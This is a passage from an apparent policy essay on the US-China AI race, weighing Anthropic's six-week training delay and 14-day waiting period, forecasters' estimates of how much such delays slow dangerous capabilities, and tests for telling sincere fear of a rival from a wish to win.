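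Part of the delay may protect the lead, because if a foreign spy stole the weights of a company's powerful model, the rival would gain months of progress. Someone who cared only about beating China could therefore support a delay to improve security. The time spent on alignment is better evidence of concern about accidents.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed, so much of the work that leads to later models stays on schedule.

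Waiting periods would do more, because they apply again to every new model. The forecasters estimate these median delays, with a good deal of uncertainty:

| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

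The first row applies if the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff, and the second if it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day period as an experiment. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, so its sacrifice goes beyond the delayed training run.

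The decision could have been expensive for Anthropic even if it had little effect on the date of dangerous AI. A company can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if the field as a whole is barely delayed. The company's losses matter more for judging its sincerity, while the 2 to 3 days matter more for judging how much the decision protects against disaster.

### How long safety would take

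Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to keep China from building superintelligence first, and both think the current pace is too fast. They disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thought in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

If Lifland is right, no American lead is long enough, and the United States needs an agreement with China. Even Amodei's estimate of a year or two is at least as long as the 6-to-12-month lead he describes. He can reply that the lead need not stay the same. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead while American companies slow down, but they could also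 make China more afraid.

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

Under this plan, the United States would try to find out how determined China is. Whether a leader should wait depends on how likely its rival is to wait too, and a pause would help the United States judge that. But a pause would also use up some of the US lead, and one long enough for serious negotiations could use up most of it.

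### Telling fear from a convenient reason to race

As in the lottery contest, effort alone does not show whether someone fears a rival or wants the prize. The two motives lead to different behaviour only when something about the rival changes or when opposing the rival requires giving something up.

| Situation | Someone who mainly fears the rival | Someone who mainly wants to win |
|---|---|---|
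| The rival turns out to be further behind | Takes more precautions | Keeps going at full speed |
| The rival offers restraint that both sides can check | Accepts | Looks for reasons to refuse |
| A trusted competitor moves ahead | Lets it win, or helps | Keeps competing |
| A measure would weaken the rival but reduce one's own sales | Supports it | Opposes it |

The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and it now lets Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the policy could reflect a sincere but different view of how to stay ahead. But the policy is hard to reconcile with the belief that a Chinese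 victory would be almost as bad as a disaster.

Amodei's support for export controls is some evidence that his fear is sincere, but self-interest could also explain it. Anthropic sells AI models, not chips, so the controls hurt its foreign competitors and cost it little. Support from Nvidia, which sells the chips, would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI's Charter, which promises to help a trusted competitor, describes the situation in the third row. The promise would be easier to believe if OpenAI named the companies that currently qualify or let an outside panel decide. If OpenAI judged every company that got ahead to be unacceptable, it would look as though OpenAI simply wanted to win.

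Nobody has yet offered the kind of restraint in the second row. The United States and China have a hotline but no agreement on the pace of AI development, and American companies have said they would slow down together but have not done so. An offer that included a date, inspectors and a limit on computing power would reveal more about both sides than another statement of concern, because a participant racing only out of fear would no longer have a reason to race.

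Statements about the future could also help if they were specific enough to be proved wrong. Amodei promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but his promise does not define what would count as proof or cover the rival. He could say how much longer Anthropic would wait if Chinese models fell two years behind. The training delay can be checked sooner. Anthropic said the delay would last at least six weeks because the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment. In January, it can publish that standard and show that it has met it, or wait longer if it has not.
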